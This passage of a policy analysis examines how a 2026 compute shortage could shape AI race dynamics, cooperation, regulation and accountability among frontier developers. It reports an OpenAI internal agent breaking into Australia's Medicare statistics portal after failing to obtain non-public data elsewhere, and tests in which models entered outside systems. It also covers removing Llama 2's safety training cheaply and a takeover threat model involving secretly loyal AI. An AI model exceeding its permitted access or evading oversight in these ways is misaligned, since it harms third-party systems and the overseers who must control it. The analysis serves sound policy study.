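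Under Gan's equations, halving every lab's compute, without changing how labs divide it, lengthens the takeoff period at full speed from 18 months to about 22. The delay is fairly short because compute still doubles every six months and halving it slows research by only about 30%. If compute stopped growing at the start, the same progress would take about 32 months. With Gan's chosen values, extra months reduce the total danger as long as safety learning continues.

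But a shortage could also slow safety researchers if they need many chips to test their methods. OpenAI's 2023 pledge to devote 20% of its compute to controlling future superintelligent systems suggests that at least some of this work needs a lot of compute. How much a shortage would slow safety research is therefore one of the main factors in whether scarcity would help.

Developers can also free up compute for safety research by giving customers less. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models a lab that initially uses 50% of its compute for capability research, 5% for safety and 45% for customers. A regulator can require the lab to move compute from customers to safety, as long as customers lose no more than the equivalent of about two months of service. If most of the extra safety work happens early, the probability of catastrophe falls from 75% to 51%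 in one scenario and from 25% to 14% in a milder one, and capability research doesn't have to slow down.

That becomes harder when customers already have too little compute, because each further cut hurts them more. In most of the cases Gan calculates, larger transfers to safety make capability research a better source of the compute. A regulator could order a lab to take it from there, but a struggling developer might cut safety work first, because it needs customers to pay for its chips and a strong next model to keep those customers. The paper models a single lab under a regulator's control, so it doesn't test this possibility.

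### What the models predict together

The effect of a shortage on risk depends on the assumptions in the last column:

| Change | Speed | Risk of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer developers, same compute each | Slower | Lower in most models, but higher in Polborn's if at least two remain |
| Fewer developers sharing the same total | Slower | Lower if less rivalry moves resources to safety |
| Fewer developers, less compute each | Much slower | Usually lower if each developer adds its own risk; otherwise a severe shortage can raise it |
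| Fewer developers, very unequal compute | Depends mainly on the leader | Lower if the leader uses its freedom to be careful |
| Fewer developers, slightly unequal compute | Uncertain | Can be higher, because the leaders still feel pressure from rivals |

Researchers could narrow this down by measuring a, b and t. They would train models of several sizes, spend different amounts of compute on making each one safe, and count dangerous failures. If ten times the safety compute doubled the odds of safe behaviour, a would be about 0.3. If doubling performance halved those odds, t would be 1.

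Measuring b is difficult because performance in the model means the ability to win, so a developer with twice its rival's performance is twice as likely to win. If doubling performance takes ten times the compute, b is also about 0.3, and t equals the dividing line, a/b = 1. If it takes a thousand times the compute, as in the earlier example about fast followers, b is 0.1, and more expensive compute would make developers safer only if t were above 3.

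There is some evidence that a and b are similar. Jensen and colleagues cite research in which a language model's helpfulness and harmlessness improved in similar ways as the model grew. However, refusing harmful requests is very different from avoiding a catastrophe, and the finding provides little evidence about t.

The critical number of firms is harder to measure because it depends on what developers believe. In the simple race above, it equals 2 + 1/L, where L is a firm's loss from a disaster divided by the value of winning. If developers think they would lose ten times what winning is worth, the critical number is 2.1, so even three firms are too many. If they think they would lose a tenth of what winning is worth, the number is 12. Surveys of laboratory leaders might help, though these leaders would have reasons to exaggerate their caution.

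Researchers could get more direct evidence from the 2026 shortage by comparing which work was cut at laboratories with and without secure chip supplies. If those without secure supplies cut safety work more than capability research, that would count against the hope that scarcity makes developers careful. Laboratories would first have to disclose how much compute they use for each.

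## Experiments, simulation games and agreements among a few developers

In race models, developers work out their own interests correctly and act on them. Economists have long tested whether people do this in ordinary markets by paying them to run imaginary companies. Researchers have run far fewer such experiments on AI races, and frontier developers have so far made only a handful of real agreements.

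### Two sellers and four sellers

In a typical market experiment, each participant decides every round how much to produce, and the price falls as total output rises. Economists call this a Cournot market. Hanaki and Masiliūnas (2021), in *Market Concentration and Incentives to Collude in Cournot Oligopoly Experiments*, started from one in which the price is 81 minus total output and each unit costs 1 to make. Before they scaled the payments, that rule gives these results:

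| | Two firms: output each | Two firms: profit each | Four firms: output each | Four firms: profit each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The firms maximise their joint profit | 20 | 800 | 10 | 400 |
| No firm can gain by changing its output alone | 26.7 | 711 | 16 | 256 |
| The price falls to cost | 40 | 0 | 20 | 0 |

The middle row is the Nash equilibrium. If firms produce less than that without having agreed to, economists call it tacit collusion.

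Huck, Normann and Oechssler (2001), in *Two are Few and Four are Many*, ran such markets with two to five firms. They found some collusion with two firms, about the equilibrium output in most cases with three, and no collusion with four or five. Later findings differ mainly on whether collusion falls when a fourth firm is added to three. Horstmann (2016), in *Tacit Collusion in Oligopolies and Regulated Industries*, pooled earlier experiments, added new ones and found three and four firms equally competitive. The published version of that research, Horstmann, Krämer and Schnurr's *Number Effects and Tacit Collusion in Experimental Oligopolies* (2018), includes two experiments with 368 participants and finds that collusion falls from two firms to three and again from three to four.

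More time doesn't seem to help larger groups collude much. When Oechssler, Roomets and Roth ran markets for 1,200 periods, pairs of firms slowly became collusive, but no group of four did so permanently. Letting firms communicate helps more. Fonseca and Normann (2012), in *Explicit vs. Tacit Collusion*, found that firms setting prices earned more when they could communicate, regardless of the number of firms.

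On this evidence, a shortage would do little for cooperation if it cut the field from five developers to four, but might do a lot if it cut the field to two. Removing a firm also changes what the others gain by cheating. In the table, two colluding firms each earn 89 more than in equilibrium, and one that cheats can earn another 100. With four firms, each earns 144 more by colluding and can earn another 225 by cheating, so the temptation to cheat is greater relative to the gain from colluding.

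To isolate the effect of the number of firms, Hanaki and Masiliūnas kept the rewards for colluding and cheating the same for two, three and four firms. They did this by making each firm's price depend on its rivals' average output instead of their total. In these markets, with 264 participants, the number of firms had no effect on average output or profit, though smaller markets produced more extreme choices, both collusive and competitive. If the result carries over to AI, losing a competitor makes developers more cooperative only if it also makes cheating less attractive. Two developers competing for a prize that only one can win might cooperate no better than four.

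Larger groups may have another difficulty, which Martinez-Martinez and Normann call strategic uncertainty. Even if everyone would gain by cooperating, each member has to trust all the others to do it. If a developer thinks each rival is 80% likely to keep a promise, and that rivals decide independently, the chance that all of them keep it is 80% with one rival, 51% with three and 41% with four.

### Fixing prices and holding back research

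Sellers who collude all profit immediately at their customers' expense, whereas developers who slow down give up revenue now to make a disaster less likely later. A rival that refuses to join gets the same protection without slowing down. Sellers can also see the market price, while a laboratory can hide how fast its research is going. Participants in these experiments know their payoffs, but AI developers disagree about how dangerous their models are.

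Public-goods experiments are closer to the safety problem. Participants choose how much of their own money to put into a fund that benefits the whole group. In research that Hanaki and Masiliūnas review, people gave less when the group grew from four to ten. That difference disappeared when experimenters held constant what each person got back from a contribution, so here too group size mattered mainly through incentives.

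The market experiments may be a better guide to what a few suppliers of computing power would do. Horstmann tested a market in which two firms sold to the public and also supplied a third firm that competed with them. Cloud companies with their own models are in a similar position when they rent chips to independent laboratories. Competition between the two suppliers sometimes led to wholesale and retail prices above the monopoly level. Making the suppliers commit to their wholesale prices reduced this effect substantially. Having only a few suppliers may therefore lead more readily to high prices for the developers that depend on them than to caution.

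### A two-player AI race

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) reports an experiment with 338 people recruited online. They played in pairs, each as a company racing to develop a technology. In every round, both players chose Safe or Unsafe development at the same time. They could see each other's previous choice, progress and accumulated risk.

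A Safe choice moved a player forward 1 step, and an Unsafe one 1.5 steps. Each player earned 1 unit in a round if both chose Safe and 2 if both chose Unsafe. If they chose differently, the Unsafe player earned 2.4 and the Safe one 0.6. The race lasted at least five rounds, then had a 20% chance of ending after each round, and averaged nine rounds. The player who was ahead at the end won 100 units, and tied players split the prize.

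A winner who had chosen Unsafe could lose all their earnings. The chance of this was the share of rounds in which they had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. Players who lost the race didn't face this risk.

These rules strongly reward a little cheating. In a nine-round race, if both players always choose Safe, each gets 59 units. If one of them chooses Unsafe just once, that player wins by half a step and can expect about 103 units, even with the 60% maximum, while the other gets 8.6. If both always choose Unsafe, each can expect only about 27.

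Fernández Domingos and Han registered two main predictions in advance, and both failed. Participants chose Unsafe about as often with a 90% maximum as with a 60% maximum, and those who liked risk in a separate test were no more likely to choose it. The finding in the paper's title comes from an exploratory analysis of 2,888 decisions.

The rival's previous choice was the best predictor of whether a player would choose Unsafe. For a player who had chosen Safe in the previous round and was level in the race, seeing the rival choose Unsafe nearly doubled the odds of choosing Unsafe next. There was weaker evidence that falling behind also mattered. After a round in which both had played Safe, each step behind raised the odds of an Unsafe choice by about 34%. This effect was barely statistically significant (p = 0.048), and it was not significant when the analysis left out players' first-round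 choices (p = 0.113). For a player who had just chosen Unsafe against a Safe rival, the estimated odds of choosing Unsafe again fell slightly with each step behind.

Fernández Domingos and Han also simulated a population of players who copied successful strategies. When the maximum risk was 10%, always choosing Unsafe did best. At 60%, the best strategy was to start with Unsafe and then copy the rival, and at 90% it was to start with Safe and then copy the rival. This suggests that caution can spread between rivals if recklessness harms the reckless player enough. Much of the harm from an AI disaster would fall on other people, and the experiment left that out.

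### If scarcity leaves two unequal developers

The experiment gives some reason to worry about a shortage that leaves one developer slightly behind another. The weaker developer might cut corners to catch up, and the leader might then do the same. This agrees with the race models in which a small advantage is more dangerous than a large one.

A very large gap could have a different effect. An Unsafe player gains only half a step a round on a Safe one, so a player three steps behind needs six rounds to catch up. After the fifth round, a race lasts only four more on average, so a player that far behind has little chance of winning by taking risks. A developer with a tenth of the leader's chips might likewise give up on the frontier, or it might gamble on an untested method. The experiment can't show which is more likely, because all its players started level and chose from the same speeds.

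Differences in size also make tacit cooperation less likely. Davies and Olczak (2008) found in European merger cases that the European Commission seemed to expect tacit collusion only between two firms of fairly similar size. They saw the same pattern in laboratory experiments. If a shortage left two developers, one much larger than the other, they would therefore lose much of the advantage in cooperating that small groups seem to have in the laboratory.

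### Intelligence Rising

Intelligence Rising is a role-playing game in which teams act as governments and technology companies racing towards very powerful AI. A game usually includes the United States, China and companies such as Google, Microsoft or Baidu. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws lessons from 43 games played between September 2020 and July 2024, which lasted almost 200 hours in total.

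Players competed for computing power, researchers and data. Power over AI was very unequal, partly because frontier models needed so much compute. Taiwan often came up, and players sometimes used hard power over it in ways that could affect the supply of chips. Disruptions to that supply slowed AI without stopping it and made the game world less stable. Few other sources consider a real cut in supply. This one suggests that greater instability could cancel out any safety gained from slower progress.

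Cooperation was difficult even though most games had only a few main players. Companies stressed safety to governments but often gave it low priority internally. Agreements to slow down usually needed a government to partner with companies or nationalise them, and deception was common even then. Several teams often reached the most powerful AI at about the same time. In many races that split along national lines, the losing side used military force to stop the winner from deploying its AI.

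These observations are weak evidence about real developers. They rest on the memories of the three lead facilitators, which an independent specialist collected through structured questions. The facilitators didn't vary the number of teams or the supply of chips while keeping everything else the same. One purpose of the game is to raise awareness of catastrophic risks, and its designers had to decide how quickly AI advances and how a chip shortage affects that pace. If several teams finish together, that may reflect the rules as much as the players' decisions. The games are more useful for finding possibilities that a simple model leaves out, such as a government attacking a rival's AI programme.

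### The White House Accord

On September 29, 2026, President Donald Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the Trump administration's new term for AI. The companies were OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia. They include all five developers that Epoch AI ranks highest on compute, along with the main supplier of their chips. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, described the four layers of controls and audits that they agreed to set up:

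1. Internal controls monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, during training and after release. They cover cyber, biological and chemical dangers.
2. A separate internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator checks the controls again.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from all of them and makes sure that the company acts.

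The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop safety standards. The accord has no penalties, and Trump called it "morally binding". It doesn't slow the race in Gan's model because it sets no limit on how fast anyone develops AI, but Gan thinks the audits could lower risk by getting companies to put more effort into safety.

Government pressure and shared interest both help explain the accord. It followed a run of safety failures, including tests in which models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta got into outside systems. According to *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026), Trump's terms were that companies should press ahead and police themselves. Signing required little of the companies and might delay stricter laws. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who has argued for slowing down, called the accord only "a start".

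Having few participants probably mattered less. Fifteen companies had signed voluntary commitments by the end of 2023, and Apple joined them in 2024, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New AI Actions* (2024). In August 2026 more than 100 companies signed an open letter urging collective action against AI-enabled cyberattacks, according to beSpacific's *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026). Large groups can evidently agree on promises that require little sacrifice. A small group might do better with one that requires more, such as leaving chips idle, but no group of frontier developers has publicly made such a promise.

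Promises without penalties depend on outsiders noticing when a company breaks them. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, by Wang, Huang and colleagues, scored 16 companies on their eight commitments from 2023, but could use only what the companies had made public. The 2026 accord adds outside auditors, who could see more, though they report to the company's own board.

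### The joint statement on cryptography

OpenAI and Anthropic are rivals, but they have worked together on particular problems. In April 2026 they and Google began sharing information about Chinese competitors that were copying their models' outputs, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026). Shared interest explains this well, since all three lose if followers can copy their models cheaply. The arrangement also shows that leading developers can cooperate to hold back those behind them.

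In a joint statement on December 5, Anthropic and OpenAI said that their researchers had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models (Anthropic, 2026). The companies had told the US government and consulted it closely about what to disclose and when. They restricted access to the findings, withheld their methods and the exact dates of discovery, and promised stronger safeguards to stop their models from helping with new attacks. They also moved up their own switch to newer encryption to the first half of 2027.

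Having only two known discoverers made secrecy easier, because either company could have ended it by publishing alone. But in July, when Anthropic had the same rivals, its *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described two other attacks in detail. Neither affected systems in use, so the danger of the later findings seems to explain the change better than the number of companies involved.

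The government also played a large part in the December statement. A few days earlier, separate warnings from officials and companies had confused even security experts, and cryptocurrency prices had plunged. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reports that the companies and the administration then issued coordinated statements to calm people. The director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, linked the companies' conduct to their promises in the White House Accord.

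So two fierce competitors can coordinate quickly when a danger is specific, both want to contain it, and a government can act as go-between. That is a hopeful sign for other safety disclosures, but much weaker evidence that the companies could agree to slow down, because keeping these findings secret didn't require either one to delay a model or give up customers.

### Competition law

Competition law makes an agreement to slow down risky for the companies involved. Horstmann explains that agreements between competitors to set prices, divide a market or limit production are illegal in most countries. The main laws are the Sherman Act in the United States and Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union. Article 101 specifically mentions agreements that limit technical development or investment, and a pact to slow AI research fits that description fairly well.

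In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW a total of €875 million because they had agreed with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust better than the law required. The agreement was illegal even though it didn't fix prices. The carmakers had held back a technology that would have helped the public. AI developers who made a similar agreement would say that the technology they were holding back might harm the public, and a competition authority would have to decide whether to believe them.

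In the United States, a safety motive doesn't exempt an agreement among competitors from antitrust law. The Supreme Court ruled in 1978 that an engineers' association couldn't ban competitive bidding on the grounds that low bids would lead to unsafe buildings. In a 1940 case against oil companies, it ruled that informal approval from officials doesn't provide an exemption either. A White House ceremony would therefore not protect an agreement among developers on how fast to build AI. Common testing standards and audits carry less legal risk, because each company remains free to develop and sell what it likes.

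Tacit collusion is harder to prosecute because there is no agreement to use as evidence. Two laboratories that slow down because each sees the other doing so would face less legal risk than two that sign a contract and inspect each other's computing records. But the race models suggest that rivals need good monitoring to keep to a slower pace, and a formal agreement is the obvious way to get that monitoring.

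There are several possible ways round this problem:

- Competition authorities could publish guidance on which kinds of safety cooperation they will allow. Anthropic asked American regulators for this in 2023.
- Developers could rely on the EU's existing exception for agreements that promote technical or economic progress. They would have to show that consumers get a fair share of the benefit, that the restrictions are necessary and that enough competition remains.
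- A government could grant a limited exemption and supervise the meetings. In 2020 the United States used the Defense Production Act to protect companies that coordinated supplies of medical equipment during the pandemic.
- A law could set the same limits for every developer, so that they wouldn't need an agreement among themselves.

Fonseca and Normann's result suggests that an exemption allowing rivals to meet to discuss safety may also make it easier for them to keep prices high. This is a good reason to let officials attend the meetings and to limit the exemption to safety. A law that applied to everyone would avoid much of this danger and would also bind companies that weren't invited to the talks. Smaller laboratories were already complaining in August 2026 that the government was keeping its rules for frontier models private (Nolan, 2026, *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*).

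### Developers outside the United States

An agreement among American companies doesn't bind Moonshot, DeepSeek or Alibaba, and no Chinese company signed the White House Accord. Anthropic and OpenAI acknowledged this limit in their cryptography statement, where they wrote that "American labs are not the only research labs". Relations between the American and Chinese governments offer little immediate help. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026) described the two as moving further apart on AI governance.

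American developers could still slow down for a while without losing their lead. Open-weight models trail by roughly three to ten months, depending on the test, so a complete pause in the United States would use up the lead in about that time if Chinese developers kept up their current pace. The lead might last longer because American developers have unreleased models, and because Chinese developers would have no new American models to learn from. A pause of several years would almost certainly need Chinese participation, or chip controls strict enough to slow Chinese developers too.

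## Entrenchment and accountability when few developers remain

If a shortage left only a few frontier developers, governments would have fewer companies to supervise. Those companies would also be harder to replace, so a government might hesitate to punish one. Customers, workers and researchers would have fewer alternatives.

### Fewer companies to inspect

Governments can keep track of AI chips more easily than software or data, which anyone can copy. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) point out in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* that a large training run needs thousands of specialised chips in buildings that draw a lot of electricity. A government can find the buildings, count the chips and deny them to a developer that breaks the rules. Fewer than one in 400,000 chips made in 2022 were AI chips for data centres, so such rules would barely affect other computing.

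Cloud companies could help enforce the rules. A cloud company could demand the results of a safety audit before renting a developer enough chips for a very large project, and could cut the developer off later for breaking the rules. Sastry and colleagues want regulators to decide who gets access, because a cloud company loses money whenever it refuses a customer.

The number of data centres matters for accountability at least as much as the number of developers. A shortage can spread chips across many small sites, as it did when OpenAI and Anthropic went looking for such sites in September 2026. Two developers spread over 50 small sites might be harder to inspect than five with one campus each.

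Having fewer developers helps regulators more with work that can't be done by counting chips, such as reading safety tests and interviewing staff. A regulator with 40 experts could assign 13 to each of three companies, but only two to each of 20.

Even a thorough inspection of the largest developers would miss some dangers. AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, took less than a hundredth of GPT-4's training compute, and a dangerous biological model might need as little. Sastry and colleagues also cite researchers who removed the safety training from Meta's open-weight Llama 2 with one GPU and $200.

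### State laws that single out large developers

Three American states already have frontier AI laws that put their main duties on a few companies. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes these laws as following the same template. Each defines a frontier developer as one that trains a model using more than 10²⁶ operations, and a large frontier developer as one that also had revenue above $500 million in the previous year, including its affiliates' revenue.

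Training a model with 10²⁶ operations would take about 10,700 H100s a year, assuming, as Sastry and colleagues do, that training uses 30% of the chip's peak 16-bit speed. Renting those chips for the year would have cost about $220 million at March 2026 prices. Alibaba's largest known training run of 2025 used less than a sixth as many operations.

Large frontier developers have to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risk and follow it. The laws define a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Normally every three months, large developers also have to send the state a summary of any assessment of the risks from models they use internally. Smaller frontier developers have lighter duties, such as reporting serious incidents and publishing basic facts about each new model.

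| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | Illinois, SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027, with some main duties from 2028 |
| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
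| Notable feature | Protects whistleblowers | Large developers pay the regulator's costs | Yearly independent audit from 2028 |

The details come from the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. The New York act's starting date is from the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, and the Illinois fines are from MS Law Group's *Illinois Takes Aim at Frontier AI*, published before the governor signed the bill.

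Illinois has the strongest check on whether developers are telling the truth. The auditor can see unredacted documents, can't have a financial interest in the developer, and is paid regardless of the result. But the developer chooses the auditor and can remove trade secrets and security details before publishing the report.

The fines are tiny for a frontier developer. Anthropic spent about $2 million an hour on compute in the first half of 2026, so a $3 million fine would pay for about an hour and a half of its computing. Bad publicity or a lawsuit would probably worry the company more.

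The revenue test spares small companies but can also miss well-funded ones with little revenue. If Safe Superintelligence trained a model above the compute threshold, it would avoid the main duties until it had large sales, because investors' money doesn't count as revenue. New York originally defined large developers by their compute, which would have been more likely to catch such a company. According to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, the state later replaced this test with the revenue threshold and lowered the maximum fines, which had been $10 million and $30 million.

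These laws weaken the argument that supervision is only possible with few developers. Analysts expect about 30 models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*. States can still focus on the largest developers while dozens of smaller ones stay in business.

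### When a government can't do without a company

A few large companies can often lobby more effectively than many small ones. The economist Mancur Olson explained why in 1965. If weakening a rule would save an industry $1 billion, each of four equal companies would gain $250 million and would have good reason to pay for lobbyists. Each of 100 equal companies would gain only $10 million and might leave the work to the others. Sastry and colleagues warn that control over compute would give corporations another reason to try to capture their regulators.

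Developers don't always want the same rules, though. Anthropic endorsed SB 53 in 2025 while much of the industry opposed state regulation, so legislators could point to a frontier developer willing to accept the law. If a shortage removed the one company that favoured regulation, the others could more easily tell legislators that a rule was impossible to follow.

A small field also makes it harder to punish a developer severely. After the accounting firm Arthur Andersen collapsed in 2002, only four large firms were left to audit most of the world's biggest companies. When American prosecutors caught one of them, KPMG, selling illegal tax shelters, they settled in 2005 for $456 million and agreed to defer prosecution. Many observers thought the prosecutors feared leaving only three large firms. A government that depended on two or three AI developers for its cyber defence would have a similar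 problem.

Regulators also learn by comparing companies. England and Wales have special merger rules for water companies, because the water regulator judges each company's costs and service partly against the others'. An AI regulator could likewise ask why one developer reports ten times as many incidents as another, but it could not make that comparison if only one developer remained.

Customers and workers risk becoming dependent on AI companies. *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (Marciniak, 2026) describes this as "private governance", in which a company's terms of service determine what people may do, much as a law would. This is most worrying when people need a service, can't easily replace its provider, can't see how decisions are made and have no effective way to appeal. An employee whose employer uses AI to set schedules or decide promotions may face all four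 problems, since even the employer may be unable to inspect the system.

Marciniak reviews existing research and doesn't measure how much harm concentration causes. The argument also applies to a field with many developers if they all depend on the same cloud company.

### What the competition authorities found

Competition authorities have studied this dependence on cloud companies. In January 2025, staff at the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) published a report on Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic. The staff found that the cloud companies had obtained rights to share in the developers' revenue, to be consulted on their decisions and, in some cases, to be their exclusive supplier. The developers had to spend much of the money they received on their investors' cloud services.

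The staff warned that these deals could make it harder for developers to switch clouds, limit other companies' access to computing power and give the cloud companies sensitive information. They didn't accuse anyone of breaking the law.

Jing, who worked on the inquiry before leaving the FTC, thinks the spending requirements also hurt smaller cloud companies. CoreWeave might offer equally good service at a similar price, but it can't invest billions in a developer to win its business.

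Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) examined five deals in 2024 and 2025 and blocked none. It decided that Microsoft's partnerships with OpenAI and Mistral, and Amazon's and Google's with Anthropic, fell outside its merger rules. It could review the fifth deal, Microsoft's hiring of Inflection's staff, but found no serious threat to competition. The CMA concluded that Microsoft had influence over OpenAI but hadn't gained control of it, and said this decision didn't mean the partnership was free of competition concerns.

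OpenAI has since bargained to loosen some of its ties to Microsoft. It threatened to complain to competition authorities about Microsoft's cloud requirements, according to Jing. In October 2025 Microsoft gave up its right to be offered OpenAI's new computing business first, and OpenAI promised to buy another $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services. OpenAI then signed a deal with Amazon. OpenAI won these terms because it was important to Microsoft, and a small laboratory probably wouldn't have the same leverage.

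Newer deals raise similar questions. Nvidia has invested in OpenAI, xAI and CoreWeave, and in a shortage it could supply them with chips before their competitors. Jing knows of no public evidence that it has done so. She also worries that SpaceX might compete less fiercely with Anthropic because Anthropic pays it so much as a customer.

American law would make it hard to challenge a supplier that refused to serve a rival. Since a Supreme Court ruling in 2004, a plaintiff generally has to show that the supplier gave up profitable business only to harm a competitor. This would be hardest to show in a shortage, when turning a rival away costs the supplier little but does the most damage.

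### Whether universities can check the claims

Universities are an obvious source of independent experts, but they have little compute. In a 2024 study of published AI research, Besiroglu and colleagues found that purely academic teams had become less common in the most compute-intensive topics, including large language models. Academics were instead making more use of models that companies had trained and released. Besiroglu and colleagues expected this to reduce independent scrutiny of important models. A lack of chips may not be the only cause, since companies have also hired many researchers away with higher pay.

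Khandelwal and colleagues surveyed 50 academic researchers at 35 institutions in 2024. About two-thirds rated their satisfaction with their computing power at 3 or less out of 5, and only about 10% could use H100 GPUs. But the team also found that four GPUs could train a small language model in 18 days, which its original developer had trained on 64 GPUs in three days. Some useful experiments therefore need much less computing power than academics assume.

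The results of an older survey are less worrying. In 2022, Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology asked more than 400 AI researchers what limited their work, and they tended to name a shortage of talented people before a shortage of compute. But the survey took place before ChatGPT was released, and many of the researchers worked on problems that don't need huge models.

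Much of the important scrutiny of a model requires access to it, not the ability to build one. Running one copy of the open-weight Kimi K3 takes at least 18 H100s, which would cost about $370,000 a year to rent at March 2026 prices. A well-funded university group could afford that and examine the model's internal workings. It can't do the same with a closed model unless the developer agrees. Without that agreement, it can usually only send the model questions, under terms of service that may restrict what it tests.

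If a shortage drove out open-weight developers, universities would lose much of what they can study, even if they kept all their own chips. They would depend on the leading developers for access to models. Marciniak argues that researchers need enough computing capacity to avoid depending on the companies they evaluate. They also need a right of access, because they couldn't examine the inside of a closed model just by having more chips.

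### OpenAI's breach of a Medicare portal

On June 19, 2026, an OpenAI agent broke into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI had asked the agent to research medical spending. It was an internal agent without the usual safeguards of a public model, and it had just failed to get non-public data from another Australian health agency. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructed what happened next from emails and text messages that the government tabled in parliament:

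| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| By August 12 | OpenAI's security team records the breach after a review of billions of agent runs |
| September 10 | OpenAI emails a public inbox at Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare |
| September 11 | Staff notice the email |
| September 15 | Staff confirm that the portal has a weakness |
| About September 19 | The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute learn of the breach |

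*OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) reports that the government told the public about the incident on September 24 and that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese criticised OpenAI's response. OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent reached patients' records or personal information.

OpenAI therefore took up to eight weeks to find the breach and at least another four to report it. More rivals probably wouldn't have shortened that delay, because they couldn't see OpenAI's records, and a company that fears losing customers has an extra reason to keep quiet. Rivals could have helped Australia afterwards, because a government that can buy AI elsewhere can credibly threaten to cancel its contracts.

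A legal duty to report the breach promptly would have helped more, but even the new state laws probably wouldn't have required a report. They define a critical safety incident as one involving death, injury or catastrophic harm, or a model that deceives its own developer in a way that makes catastrophe more likely. The Medicare breach doesn't seem to fit this definition. The laws also require reports to American authorities, not to a foreign government whose systems an agent has entered.

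### Models that outsiders can't use

The Medicare breach also shows that a model can cause trouble before its developer releases it. In November 2026 Axios reported that many employees at OpenAI and Anthropic no longer believed their companies could safely release their strongest models. Keeping such a model internal protects the public from some misuse. But customers and universities can't test it, and the developer can still use it to write code, run experiments and plan strategy.

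Competition normally encourages developers to release models sooner, because an unreleased model earns nothing from customers. More rivals would therefore probably give outsiders an earlier look at what AI can do. But releasing a model is a dangerous way to inform outsiders if the model is unsafe. Inspectors inside the company could get the same information without a release.

The state laws make a start by requiring summaries of the risks from internal use. But those summaries are confidential and reach only a few officials, who rely largely on the developer's own assessment. If only two or three companies had such models, officials would have few independent experts to consult who had experience with similar ones.

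### Who controls Anthropic

Anthropic's share filing of October 2026 shows how little influence outside investors may have over a frontier developer. According to Fortune, the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust elects a majority of the board, and its trustees may not directly hold Anthropic stock. The seven co-founders hold, through a separate company, a single share that carries 50.1% of the vote on almost everything else. They lose this control only if fewer than three of them remain in that company for 90 days.

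This arrangement could make Anthropic safer, because ordinary shareholders couldn't vote out managers for slowing down, even if that reduced profits. But they also couldn't stop the founders from taking a risk that shareholders opposed. The trust is a partial check, although the company can amend the trust's powers.

More rivals would give customers, employees and investors alternatives, but control of AI could still rest with a few people. Mark Zuckerberg controls most of the votes at Meta, and Larry Page and Sergey Brin together control most of the votes at Google's parent, Alphabet. A new competitor would add another independent decision-maker, though probably not one accountable to the public. If only a few developers remained, the case for public oversight of each one's leadership would be stronger.

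### How AI could help a small group seize power

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar argue in a 2025 report for Forethought, a research organisation, that concentrated control of AI could let a small group take over a country. Anyone who wants to seize power today needs many people to cooperate. Soldiers can refuse to fire, and officials can resign or leak the plan. If AI systems could do the work of those people, a leader would no longer need their cooperation.

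The report describes several ways this might happen. A head of state could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey only him. An executive or engineer could secretly train a model to be loyal to them, then wait for the government and armed forces to adopt it. Or a small group could keep the best systems for hacking, persuasion and military planning to itself.

A compute shortage could make exclusive control more likely. The number of AI workers a company can run depends on how much compute it has. If OpenAI and Anthropic came to hold 84% of the world's compute, as in Epoch AI's naive projection, they could run about five times as many AI workers as the rest of the world combined, even if everyone had the same models. Better models would increase that advantage.

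Rival developers could make a takeover harder by recognising what was happening, warning the public and supplying AI systems to people who wanted to resist. But with more developers, there are also more people who could attempt a takeover. If each developer has an independent 2% chance of harbouring a serious plot, the chance of at least one plot among five developers is almost 10%. Having five developers would then be safer than having one only if the presence of rivals made each plot at least about five times less likely to succeed.

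Having many developers may well make it harder for any one of them to entrench itself if rivals have similar models and enough chips, but it probably wouldn't if one developer is far ahead. It also offers little protection against a head of state who can buy from all of them. Courts, legislatures and armed forces that refuse illegal orders would matter more in that case.

The argument also depends on abilities that AI may not have for some time. An AI system that writes excellent software can't by itself guard a building or arrest a member of parliament. But it might be too late to introduce new rules once AI systems can do such work, because the people with the best systems would then be in a strong position to resist.

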